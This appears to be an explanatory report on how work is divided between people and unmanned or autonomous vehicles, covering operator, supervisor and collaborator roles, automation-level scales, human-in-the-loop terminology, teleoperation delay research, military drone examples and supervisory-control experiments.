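# Operators, Supervisors and Collaborators: Human Roles in Controlling Unmanned and Autonomous Systems, and How Tasks Are Allocated

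## The three roles and the terms used to describe them

An unmanned vehicle is a powered machine that does assigned work in the physical world with no human operator aboard. Examples include aerial drones, ground robots, crewless boats and submersibles. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) excludes missiles and artillery from the definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this glossary for a working group of military, government and industry engineers. Somebody still has to choose where an unmanned vehicle goes, look at what its cameras send back and rescue it when it gets stuck, and designers can give much of that work to either a person or software.

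Engineers have argued for about half a century over how to split work between people and machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person and a computer might divide the work of searching underwater and recovering objects. Cook and Smallman, in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe the US Defense Department's more ambitious plan to turn the operator of a single vehicle into a manager of many vehicles and several missions at once. People disagree about whether one person can do that job, how best to divide the work, and whether that person can fairly be blamed when a machine fails. They often use one word for several different jobs, so it helps to define the terms first.

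### Operator, supervisor, collaborator

An operator controls the vehicle's movements or sensors directly and continuously. Doing this from a distance, usually through video and a control link, is called teleoperation. A supervisor sets goals, watches the machine carry them out and intervenes when needed. A collaborator shares tasks with an autonomous system, and each depends on the other.

Three tests separate the roles. The most basic concerns the control loop, the cycle of sensing and correcting that keeps a vehicle on course. When a gust pushes an aircraft left, for example, a person or a machine must detect the drift and correct it. A person who does this work is an operator. Control loops are nested, however, and many drones now steady themselves against gusts, so even a pilot with a joystick may not close the innermost loop. The role depends on who closes the loop that governs where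 the vehicle goes and where its sensors point. NIST draws the line in much the same place. Its definition of teleoperation covers both a person who works the actuators directly and one who continuously gives the machine small goals.

The other two tests are how often the person acts and whether each side's work depends on the other's. The dependence test is easy to overlook, but it is the only one that reliably identifies a collaborator.

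| Test | Operator | Supervisor | Collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closes the moment-to-moment loop? | The person | The machine | Either, depending on the task |
| How often does the person act? | Continuously | At the start, and when something needs correcting | Whenever the shared work reaches the person's part |
| Does each side depend on the other's work? | The vehicle depends on the person throughout | The machine can normally finish the task once it has a goal | Both do; neither can finish alone |

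Suppose one guard looks after a depot's perimeter at night with two air vehicles and two ground vehicles, and a sensor on the north fence raises an alarm.

As an operator, the guard uses a joystick and a video feed to fly one air vehicle to the north fence, then pans the camera along the wire by hand. The guard can look at anything, in any order, and can change course as soon as something seems odd. The other three vehicles stay where they were because the guard can fly only one at a time by hand.

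As a supervisor, the guard taps an instruction to investigate the north fence. Software picks the nearest air vehicle and one ground vehicle, plots their routes and sends them. The guard follows both vehicles on a map and steps in only if something looks wrong, such as the ground vehicle heading for a culvert that flooded that afternoon.

As a collaborator, the guard contributes partway through the job, and neither the guard nor the software can resolve the alarm alone. The air vehicle flies itself to the fence, where its software detects a warm shape in the grass but cannot distinguish a person from a deer. The guard usually can, provided the aircraft keeps its camera on the shape and circles for a second angle. The guard's answer then determines whether the software sends the ground vehicles to block the way out or back on patrol.

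A person can change roles during a shift. At 2:11 the guard is supervising all four vehicles. By 2:13 the guard is collaborating with one aircraft to identify the shape, while the second aircraft patrols the south side under ordinary supervision. At 2:16 a ground vehicle gets stuck against a fallen branch, so the guard takes the joystick and backs it out, becoming the operator of that vehicle while still supervising the others. By 2:20 the guard is supervising all four again. The role terms therefore describe a person's work on a particular task at a particular time, and they work poorly as job titles.

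The research literature mostly agrees that the roles are not strictly separate. Hussein and Abbass (2018) see no strict boundary between them in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a review of how people work with groups of robots. For example, a teammate may switch to supervising to change the mission plan. NIST allows one person to hold several roles and several people to share one.

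*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) gives a more detailed case, drawn from work with emergency responders on DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search a river for a victim. When a drone's vision software reports a likely victim with enough confidence, the drone starts tracking, and a human commander confirms or rejects the sighting. If several drones report sightings at once, a person may have to work out whether they have all found the same victim, and then order a particular drone to do the tracking. A person can also change what a drone may do, for instance by forbidding it to fly home on a low battery during a critical task. These scenarios come from design sessions and early field tests, so they are evidence of what responders expected to need, but offer little evidence of how well the system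 works. The person's role varies within this one mission. Confirming a sighting is collaboration, while changing a permission is supervision. Ordering a drone to track a victim is also supervision by the loop test, because the drone still flies itself, though giving the order may feel like hands-on control.

### Allocation, authority and responsibility

Task allocation is the assignment of each task, or part of one, to a person or a machine. NIST defines a task as a named activity that serves to achieve or maintain a goal, and a task can be divided into subtasks. Handling the fence alarm involves at least seven: register the alarm, choose a vehicle, steer it, aim the camera, interpret the picture, decide on a response and report. For most purposes, an allocation that specifies subtasks, such as "the machine does everything except interpret the picture", is more useful than one like "the machine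 handles alarms".

The guard may assign tasks on the spot, or software may assign them based on how busy the guard seems. The guard and the software may also negotiate by offering, accepting and refusing tasks. Or a third party may have set the allocation months earlier. For example, a security manager may have ruled that no ground vehicle leaves the fence line without a person's approval.

Authority is the power to perform a task or to change it. While software flies the aircraft, for example, the rules may or may not allow the guard to take back control at any moment. NIST's glossary contains a scale based only on authority, which its editors adapted from military standards for controlling drones. At level one, a person receives a vehicle's imagery or data second-hand, and at level two, directly from the vehicle. Level three adds control of the sensors and other payload. Level four adds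 control of the vehicle's movement, though it may exclude tasks that need special training, such as launch and recovery. Level five includes those tasks. A guard with level three authority could aim the camera at the warm shape but would not be allowed to move the aircraft closer to it.

Responsibility means being answerable for how a task turns out. Whoever has authority over a task is often responsible for it too, but not always. Suppose a ground vehicle, driving itself to the north fence, hits a delivery driver who has walked round the corner of a building. The software was assigned the driving. The guard had the authority to stop the vehicle, but was looking at the other screen. The security manager approved the route, and a manufacturer sold the obstacle sensor. Knowing who was driving and who could have stopped the vehicle isn't enough to determine who should answer for the injury.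 A manager who gives the guard a stop button transfers authority, but whether responsibility also transfers depends partly on whether the guard had a realistic chance of pressing it in time.

That chance depends largely on the person's workload and situation awareness. Workload is the demand that tasks place on someone's attention and effort, relative to what they can supply. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This definition follows the psychologist Mica Endsley's three levels of perception, comprehension and projection, which Hussein and Abbass and NIST both use. At the fence, the levels would be seeing the warm shape, recognising a person with bolt cutters, and expecting a hole in the wire within a minute or so. Hussein and Abbass report that both very high and very low workload harm performance, the latter because an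 under-occupied person's attention slackens.

### Ten levels and four stages

Researchers often describe the machine's share of the work with a number. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's undersea report, has ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Later writers have reworded it, and this report uses the version in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army review that took its list from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

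| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
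| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Makes every decision and acts on it, and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in practice because the software no longer needs the guard's approval to act. At level 5, the software proposes sending the second aircraft to the north fence, and if the guard doesn't respond, the aircraft stays on the ground. At level 6, the software makes the same proposal with a fifteen-second countdown, then sends the aircraft unless the guard objects.

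The ten levels cover only the choice of a decision or action, so a single number doesn't show how far the rest of a system's work is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four stages, modelled on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the depot, software might gather almost all the information by sweeping heat cameras along the wire without prompting. It might do half of the analysis, flagging warm shapes but leaving the guard to identify them. At the decision stage it might only make a suggestion, which is level 4. The action is fully automatic, because the vehicle drives itself once the guard has chosen it.

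A role is also different from a level. A level describes how far the machine carries one function, while a role describes what a person is doing, which may involve several functions on several vehicles. Our guard could supervise the aircraft at level 7 and a ground vehicle at level 5 in the same minute. People in different roles can also work at the same level. At level 4, software may suggest a heading that the guard follows by hand on the joystick, as an operator, or a destination that the guard accepts with a tap, leaving the driving to the vehicle, as a supervisor.

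The collaborator fits the scale worst of the three roles. The levels run from more human control to more machine control, and none of them shows whether either side is waiting for something only the other can provide, a gap that critics of the scale have emphasized. At the top of the scale, a person may be called a supervisor without meeting the definition, because they can watch but not intervene. Chen and colleagues note that level 10 excludes the person from decisions and actions, so monitoring becomes a vigilance task, which leads to complacency.

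### Scholtz's five roles

The other common list of roles comes from *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002) by Jean Scholtz, a researcher at NIST. Scholtz started with three roles (supervisor, operator and peer), then divided two of them to get five: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. NIST's 2008 glossary, to which Scholtz contributed, kept the five with some changes.

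Scholtz's supervisor monitors the robot and makes sure that any intervention goes to the right person, so the role requires other staff. The lone guard at the depot has nobody to hand control to and has to switch from supervisor to operator. This difference affects how many vehicles one supervisor can handle, because handing off a stuck robot is easier than freeing it personally.

The word "operator" has a broader meaning in both documents than in the three-role scheme. Scholtz uses it to cover taking over and driving the robot by remote control, as well as adjusting the parameters of its control software. NIST extends it to semi-autonomous work, in which the vehicle runs by itself between human inputs. Much of this would count as supervision by the loop test, so readers of military or engineering papers can't assume that an "operator" is steering the vehicle.

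The teammate is the role most similar to the collaborator. In NIST's definition, the teammate and the machine each perform part of the mission and coordinate when needed, which fits the dependence test fairly well. Scholtz adds that a teammate's commands may adjust to the situation but should not change the nature of the plan or mission. The three-role scheme sets no such limit on the collaborator. Whether a collaborator may change the mission depends on their authority, which can differ between systems.

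The last two roles fall outside the three because neither involves directing the vehicle's work. Scholtz's mechanic adjusts physical parts such as a camera, and NIST extends the role to software faults. A bystander only shares space with the robot. NIST's example is a human driver who meets an unmanned vehicle at a four-way stop, where each has to anticipate what the other will do. The glossary also allows for hostile bystanders, so the intruder with the bolt cutters counts as a bystander.

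### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons mostly use a different vocabulary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the usual meanings: a human in the loop is directly involved in the process, a human on the loop oversees a process that is otherwise automated, and a human off or out of the loop is absent from it. For weapons, DiNapoli quotes a more precise definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, under which the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On the ten-level scale, the boundary between "in" and "on" falls roughly between level 5, where the human approves an action, and level 6, where the human can veto it.

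The loop terms match the three roles only loosely. An operator is in the loop. A supervisor is normally on the loop, but is in it for any decision where the machine needs their approval before acting. The collaborator has no settled loop term, though *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, offers "beside the loop" for a person and a system that work in partnership. Agrawal and colleagues classify their whole river rescue as "on the loop" and call the human role purely supervisory, but a drone with low autonomy in that system must wait for a person to confirm a sighting before it starts tracking, which by the usual definition puts that person in the loop.

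Much of the confusion comes from the word "loop". *Principles into Practice* warns that many people who use these terms never say which loop they mean. A guard who approves a flight to the north fence is in the loop for the decision to send the aircraft but not for steering it, so one person could describe the guard as in the loop and another as out of it.

"Out of the loop" has two meanings. In weapons policy, it describes a design with no human involvement. In human-factors research, the study of how people perform with machines, it describes a person who is still formally in charge but has lost track of events. Hussein and Abbass write that people in this state become more like observers than supervisors, and that their ability to correct failures drops substantially. A person whose role is designed to be on the loop can still end up out of the loop in this second sense.

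US military policy uses different terms. The Pentagon sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the first corresponds roughly to "in the loop", and the closest match for the second is "on the loop". The governing directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an official description of "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it places no requirement on the guard's four vehicles if they carry only cameras.

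## The case for a hands-on operator

Direct control is the easiest of the three roles to picture, but it depends most on the equipment. A remote operator sees only what a camera and a radio link provide, and must send every correction back over the same link.

### The teleoperation loop

When the depot guard flies an air vehicle to the north fence by hand, images and commands travel in a loop. The aircraft's camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, losing whatever lies outside the frame and any detail smaller than a pixel. The radio link compresses the images to fit its capacity, delays them and sometimes drops a few. The screen shows the remaining images flat and without sound, so the guard can't feel the wind push the aircraft or hear the fence rattle. The guard judges from the screen where the aircraft is and what the shape in the grass might be, then moves the joystick. The link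 sends the command to the aircraft, the motors carry it out, and the camera records the result.

Draper, in *Human factors in telemanipulation*, drew on about fifteen years of building and running remote-controlled arms at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In Draper's account, operators act to get the picture they want, and they run into trouble whenever an action changes the picture in a way they don't expect. The picture may change late or in an odd direction, for example when the camera points sideways and a push forward slides the scene across the screen. It may also hold too little information for the operator to notice the change, because television shows coarse shapes but loses fine detail. Draper thought practice could reduce these effects but never remove them.

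### What direct control offers

The best reason to accept these losses is that people can handle situations nobody planned for. Draper treats this as the main point of remote-controlled arms, which combine human problem-solving with a machine that can survive the site or is expendable. Suppose the warm shape at the fence is a teenager whose jacket has caught on the wire. Software that sorts shapes into people, animals and vehicles would correctly label the teenager a person but might have no suitable response. A guard flying the aircraft by hand can back it off, keep the camera on the wire and phone for help, even if no designer foresaw the situation.

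Direct control also makes intent easy to read. The vehicle turns left because the guard pushed the stick left, so nobody has to work out why the software turned it, and a recording of the stick movements shows what the guard attempted at each moment. A guard who flies every shift also stays in practice, while one who takes the stick twice a year will probably do so when something has already gone wrong, and fly badly.

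Hands-on control also helps establish responsibility. If the guard was steering the ground vehicle when it hit the delivery driver, an investigator can name the person who acted. That is very useful to a court or an army, even if a delayed image or a badly aimed camera gave the guard little chance of preventing the injury.

The argument from unfamiliar scenes gets weaker as software improves, but the arguments about intent, skill and responsibility would hold even with very good software, because they depend on a person having done the steering.

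### The 2020 gunnery trial

The US Army tested hands-on control of armed ground robots at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Eight soldiers served as the robots' drivers and gunners, working from inside two modified armoured vehicles crewed by four more soldiers. The soldiers practised in simulation and then on the real machines before firing live rounds on a gunnery course, to standards the Army wrote for crewed vehicles. Evaluators timed each engagement and scored it out of 100, with 70 as the pass mark.

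The published results cover four robot crews and seven engagements.

| Crew | Engagements passed (of 7) | Total score (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 | 299 |

(The original prints 684 for crew 3, but the seven scores add up to 689, and the published average of 568.3 only works with that figure.)

Crew 7, the least experienced, was slow to find targets and then slow to hit them. All five failed engagements in the trial scored 5 points or fewer, and no pass scored below 85, which means the crews either did well or failed almost completely. Six of the seven engagements were defensive, so the scores are probably better evidence about aiming than about driving under fire.

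The soldiers were much less impressed than the scores might suggest. The robots' drivers rated their trust in their cameras and related awareness systems at about 26 out of 100 on average, and the gunners at about 51. The drivers rated the vehicle's autonomous ability at 1.43 on a seven-point scale. Even after substantial training, soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology. These reactions were partly due to unfinished software, since the vehicles had a speed limit in autonomous mode and suffered technical faults.

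Every crew used direct control, so the trial can't show how it compares with other forms of control. It does show that soldiers new to these machines could often meet the Army's ordinary shooting standard by remote control. Each robot needed two people to run it. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006) summarises an earlier Army demonstration, which found that each ground vehicle needed its own soldier during an attack, though one soldier could manage several in calmer conditions.

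### Delay, and the habit of moving and waiting

Delay does the most damage to direct control, and engineers have studied it since the 1960s, when they hoped to operate machinery in space from the ground. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block using a simple remote arm, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. In a follow-up with simple and complex tasks, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators adopted the same strategy without prompting. They made a short movement blind, stopped, waited for the delayed picture to show the result, and moved again.

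Stopping to wait is a sensible response because it breaks the cycle of over-correction. Suppose the guard's ground vehicle drifts left on a link with a two-second delay. The guard steers right, but for two seconds the screen still shows the vehicle drifting left, so the guard steers further right. By the time the first correction appears, the vehicle has turned much too far, and the guard starts steering back to the left. Moniruzzaman, Rassau and colleagues (2022), in *High Latency Unmanned Ground Vehicle Teleoperation Enhancement by Presentation of Estimated Future*, note that such over-correction can end in loss of control, and that higher speeds make it worse.

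The price of waiting is regular enough to calculate. Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. In simplified form:

*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N* × (*d* + *r*)

Here *T*₀ is the time the task takes with no delay, *N* is how many times the operator stops to wait, *d* is the delay between sending a command and seeing its effect, and *r* is the time the operator needs to react to the new picture.

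Suppose the guard has to reverse the ground vehicle through a gate. With no delay on the link, this takes 12 seconds and ten small corrections. With a two-second delay and a fifth of a second to react, each correction adds 2.2 seconds, so the job takes 12 + 22 = 34 seconds. If a narrower gate needs fifteen corrections, it takes 45 seconds, even if the driving itself is no slower. A one-minute run down a straight track with only two corrections takes just over 64 seconds. The added time depends much more on precision than on distance, because precise work needs more corrections and the operator has to wait out the full delay for each.

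Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this on a more capable arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running videotape through two recorders. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg, for a total of 360 trials. The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay, though Black notes that this ratio is a coincidence of the particular delay used. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. Precision also mattered in the way the formula implies. Shrinking the hole in the plate from 1 inch to 0.625 made a significant difference to positioning time under delay, but no clear difference with a live picture.

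Waiting was tiring as well as slow. The students struggled to hold their hands still for 3.5 seconds, and even breathing could shift the arm enough to spoil a fine alignment. Black recommended a brake that would lock the arm while the operator waited.

Much shorter delays also impair control of a moving vehicle. According to *TORIS* (2013), which describes a driving aid for ground robots, a delay of 170 milliseconds significantly degrades driving, and one of more than a second usually makes drivers alternate between moving and waiting. Current links don't always stay within 170 milliseconds. In a test with a one-tenth-scale car on a real wireless network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 on the way back. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier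 findings that remote drivers tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones, presumably because drivers can learn to allow for a constant lag.

### The crew of an MQ-9

A ground vehicle can stop while its driver waits for a picture, but an aeroplane can't. The US Air Force flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed surveillance drone, by satellite from ground stations that may be on another continent. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres high, and back down. The pilot therefore waits at least half a second, plus any processing time, to see a command take effect. An aircraft landing at 50 metres a second travels 25 metres in that time. To avoid this delay, the Air Force traditionally had a separate crew near the runway handle take-off and landing over a direct radio link. The Reaper has since gained automatic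 take-off and landing.

The mission crew, which many people would take as the model of remote piloting, does only part of its work by direct control. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, and the sensor operator aims the cameras and keeps the targeting laser on the target. The autopilot holds the aircraft in its orbit for long stretches, and during these the pilot is a supervisor by the loop test. The sensor operator spends more of the flight hands-on, steering the camera.

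The crew supports the argument about naming who acted. In a strike, one person releases the weapon and another holds the laser on the target. But commanders and analysts elsewhere may have chosen the target and approved the attack, so naming the crew only partly answers who acted.

### Predictor displays

A predictor display reduces the need to wait. A computer at the operator's end uses the commands already sent and a model of how the vehicle responds to calculate where the vehicle should be now, and draws a marker there over the old picture. The operator steers the marker, which responds to the joystick at once.

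Verplank, Sheridan's co-author on the undersea report, tested this on a simulated submersible in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*. The simulation assumed a sound link through the water, with a one-second delay each way and eight seconds needed to send a single coarse picture, so the operator waited at least ten seconds to see a command take effect. Without the marker, the operator could follow the course only by moving very slowly, and covering half of it took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the marker, the operator finished the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures. The full course would have taken about ten minutes at the unaided pace, so the marker saved roughly two-thirds of the time. Verplank called the results preliminary. The simulated vehicle was very simple, there were no currents, and the experiment covered one set of delays.

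In the formula, the marker reduces the number of waits but does not change the delay. If it let the guard skip eight of the ten stops at the gate, the job would take about 16 seconds instead of 34.

Later tests on land vehicles support the same conclusion. In *Experimental Validation of Operator Aids for High Speed Vehicle Teleoperation*, Kelly, Chan and colleagues (2012) tested ten drivers on a difficult course in four configurations, three times each, and found predictive displays and stabilised video among the most valuable aids. In *Long Distance Teleoperation*, Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center reports that its delay-compensating interface improved speed, controllability and driving errors by 60%. This is a developer's figure for its own product, but an improvement is plausible.

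The weakness of the marker is that it shows the vehicle's estimated current position on delayed video. The estimate will be wrong if the wheels are spinning in mud, and the display can't warn of a pedestrian who stepped out a second ago. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) traces a shift from geometric calculation towards machine-learning systems that generate the predicted video. These newer designs may make mistakes harder to notice, because a generated frame looks like camera footage, while a marker is visibly an estimate.

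### Narrow pictures and broken links

A person's two eyes together see more than 200 degrees horizontally, and one forward camera covers much less. Operators recover some of the missing information from depth cues in the flat picture, such as shadows, perspective and overlapping objects. Black's students began with the shadows, then learned to waggle the arm around its target until the alignment looked right. This worked well with live video but was impossible with a 3.5-second delay. A narrow picture and a slow link together are therefore worse than a designer would guess from testing each alone.

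Crews can also help each other see. In transcripts of four gunnery runs at Fort Carson, words such as "look" and "saw" made up about 6 to 8% of the talk in most runs and about 4% in the worst-scoring run, compared with 2.7% in ordinary language. Four runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that people working from poor pictures talk a lot about what they can see.

A lost link is worse than a slow one because it ends direct control, so designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do without its operator. A ground robot can stop. An MQ-9 follows a route its crew loaded beforehand. A small attack drone a few metres above the ground has nowhere safe to wait and will often crash. In war, the enemy also breaks links by jamming the frequencies that carry the commands or the video. Jamming is the most serious objection to hands-on control in combat, since an operator's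 skill is useless once the commands stop arriving.

### Assistance that keeps the operator driving

Much of the software on a teleoperated vehicle exists to make hand control manageable. Some drones, for example, steady themselves against gusts. Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, smoothed the driver's joystick commands, lowered the permitted rates as the delay grew, and stopped the vehicle when the commands and video fell out of sync. In *TORIS*, pushing the joystick set a heading and a distance to travel instead of the usual speed and rate of turn. The Army-funded Stingray Project, described in Tech Briefs, combined immersive remote viewing with partly automatic driving so that small robots could keep up with infantry on city streets.

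With this help, the guard no longer has to correct for gusts or worry about every kerb, and has more time for the picture. When the vehicle swerves, the guard may not know at once whether the stick or the obstacle avoidance caused it. But the guard is still driving. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, draw a similar boundary, based on the car industry's standard. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant supplies information, such as a new path, when an automated car meets a situation it can't manage, and the car does the driving throughout.

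A rough way to tell whether a person is operating a vehicle is to see what happens when they let go of the controls. If the vehicle hovers, stops or holds its last course, the person was operating it, however much the software was assisting. If it goes on to finish the task, the person has given up the operator's role, at least for that period.

### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Ukrainian drone pilots now hand control to software at the end of a flight. They fly first-person-view drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually into a target. Jamming can cut the video in the last seconds of the flight, so manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, software on the drone that flies the final stretch without the link.

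NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drone dozens of military units use. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick and chose a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which would last 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The head of the test team said that such drones are hard to jam and that humans select the target. The report illustrates the handover well, but NPR watched a maker's demonstration against one car in an open field, which is weak evidence of how often the handover succeeds in battle.

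Drones with terminal guidance have become cheap enough for wide use. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes one in the $500 class that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away.

Until the software locks onto the target, this is hands-on control and keeps its main advantages. A person finds the target, judges it and can be identified as the one who chose it. The software then steers for the last 500 metres. The pilot can still call off the attack only if the control link holds, but designers built the feature to work without that link. If the link fails, the pilot can't intervene and so isn't supervising the attack either.

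The pilot may also be exercising less judgment at the earlier stage. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Ukrainian for "found, struck"), quotes a description of software that picks out a target from a kilometre away and puts a box around it, when the pilot may not see the target at all. A pilot who confirms a box around something too faint to make out still chooses to attack, but contributes much less of the human judgment that direct control is supposed to provide.

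## The case for a hands-off supervisor

The Ukrainian pilot hands over control for the last 500 metres because jamming might otherwise end the flight. Supporters of supervisory control, in which a person gives only occasional instructions, think people should hand over control much earlier, and in ordinary conditions too. The person would still have plenty to do, since Thomas Sheridan, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) behind the ten-level scale, divided a supervisor's job into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

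### The five functions at the fence

Most of the planning happens before any alarm sounds. The depot guard decides what a good response would be, perhaps getting a camera to the north fence within two minutes and keeping one aircraft in reserve in case of a second intruder. This takes some knowledge of the machines. The heat camera can't tell a person from a deer at 200 metres, and a guard who doesn't know this will plan a flight too high to be useful.

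Sheridan uses "teaching" to mean putting the plan into a form the machine can carry out. This can involve writing a program, demonstrating a movement or, at the depot, tapping "investigate" and then the north fence. Many of the guard's mistakes will happen at this step. If the culvert flooded this afternoon and nobody marked it on the map, the software will plan a route through the water.

Once the vehicles set off, the guard monitors them, choosing where to look. The ground vehicle near the culvert deserves more attention than the aircraft in open sky. If the ground vehicle slows unexpectedly, the guard can intervene by redrawing the route, canceling the trip or, most drastically, taking the joystick. Redrawing the route is another round of teaching.

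Learning is the easiest function to skip on a busy site. The guard may find from the week's log that four of the last five alarms came from deer using the same gap in the hedge, and change the standing plan so that the aircraft looks there first. Sheridan described the functions as nested loops. Monitoring repeats every few seconds, an intervention sends the supervisor back to teaching within minutes, and learning changes the plan over days or weeks.

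### The SUPERMAN experiments

Around 1980, Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervision with direct control of a remote arm, using a system they called SUPERMAN. People watched the arm on television, but the link had no delay, which favoured direct control.

The experiments covered four kinds of manual control. The crudest was a set of switches that drove each of the arm's movements separately. The second was a joystick that did the same at variable speed. In the other two, the person moved a replica arm and the remote arm copied it. One of these also had force feedback, so the person could feel the remote arm push against things.

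Under supervision, the person and the computer split each task at a different point.

| Task | The person's part | The computer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Press a button | Everything else |
| Return the tool | Press a button | Everything else |
| Remove a nut | Move the hand to the nut, line it up and signal | Unscrew the nut |
| Sort 13 scattered samples by size | Place the hand over each sample and choose a bucket | Put the sample in the bucket and bring the hand back |
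| Open or close a valve | Line up the hand and signal which way to turn | Turn the valve, checking the resistance to tell when to stop |
| Fill a bucket with soil | Decide where and when to dig, and position the shovel | Scoop the soil and drop it in the bucket |

A single signal could start the whole nut-removal routine. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If a sensor registered enough resistance, the nut was still on its bolt, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated the cycle. The computer stored these movements relative to the hand's starting position, so one lesson worked for nuts in other places. The person could stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the manual control.

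Seven people made 680 runs in total. Brooks had more than 200 hours of practice with such arms, four others had about 20 hours of training, and two beginners had three hours.

Supervision led to fewer errors than manual control in every case, and it was faster than three of the four manual methods. The fourth, a replica arm with force feedback, was slightly faster than the computer. Brooks and Sheridan blamed the computer's slower times partly on the calculations it had to do before moving. They also saw people adapt their movements, while the computer had to follow more rigid paths. Faster processors have since removed most of the calculation delay, but rigid paths can still slow a robot in a cluttered space.

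People did make one new kind of error. When sorting samples, they sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer put the sample in the wrong bucket. Supervision seems to replace some movement errors with instruction errors, which may be harder to notice because the machine moves so smoothly.

Brooks and Sheridan split the time for a supervised task into two parts:

*T* = *tᵢ* + *tₚ*

Here *tᵢ* is the time the person needs to set up the task, and *tₚ* is the time the computer needs to perform it. *tₚ* was the same whichever manual control the person had used for the set-up, but *tᵢ* was longer with clumsier controls. Supervision therefore helped most with fetching and returning the tool, where the person only had to press a button. It helped on every task when people used switches or a joystick, and on tasks where touch mattered when they used the replica arm without force feedback.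 The beginners gained more than the trained operators, presumably because supervision removed most of the work that needed manual skill.

These results favor supervision, but they come from very few people, one of whom had built the system. Only one person attempted the valve and digging tasks. The timings also exclude the time spent teaching the computer. If writing and testing the nut routine took 30 minutes, and the routine saved 45 seconds per nut, it would save time overall only after the fortieth nut. That effort would be worthwhile on an assembly line, but not for a single stuck valve on the seabed.

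### Calling a play

Supervisors shouldn't have to write a new routine while responding to an intruder, so designers can prepare and name routines in advance. The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller and his colleagues called such a routine a play, after American football, where a quarterback calls out a few words and ten teammates know where to run. The supervisor calls a play, and the software fills in the vehicles, routes and timing.

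In the 2010s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory worked with Army and Navy researchers to build a control station called IMPACT around this idea. The Army and Navy researchers have also used it for an experiment on team structure. In IMPACT's main scenario, one person helps defend a military base with a mix of air, ground and surface vehicles. The job is similar to our depot guard's, except that the guard has no boats.

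The guard needs to give only a task and a place to call a play. Suppose the guard selects an inspection and touches the north fence on the map. The software checks which vehicles are free, which carry a suitable camera and how long each would take to arrive. It then chooses a vehicle and draws a proposed route. The guard can accept, edit or cancel the proposal. For example, the guard might swap in the second aircraft because the first has been losing battery power all week, or move the route away from some houses.

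The guard can also decide how much detail to give. He or she might accept the software's first suggestion on a hectic night and specify the aircraft, height and direction of approach on a quiet one. Supporters of plays see this as a big advantage over fixed automation, because the same person can delegate a lot or a little without changing systems.

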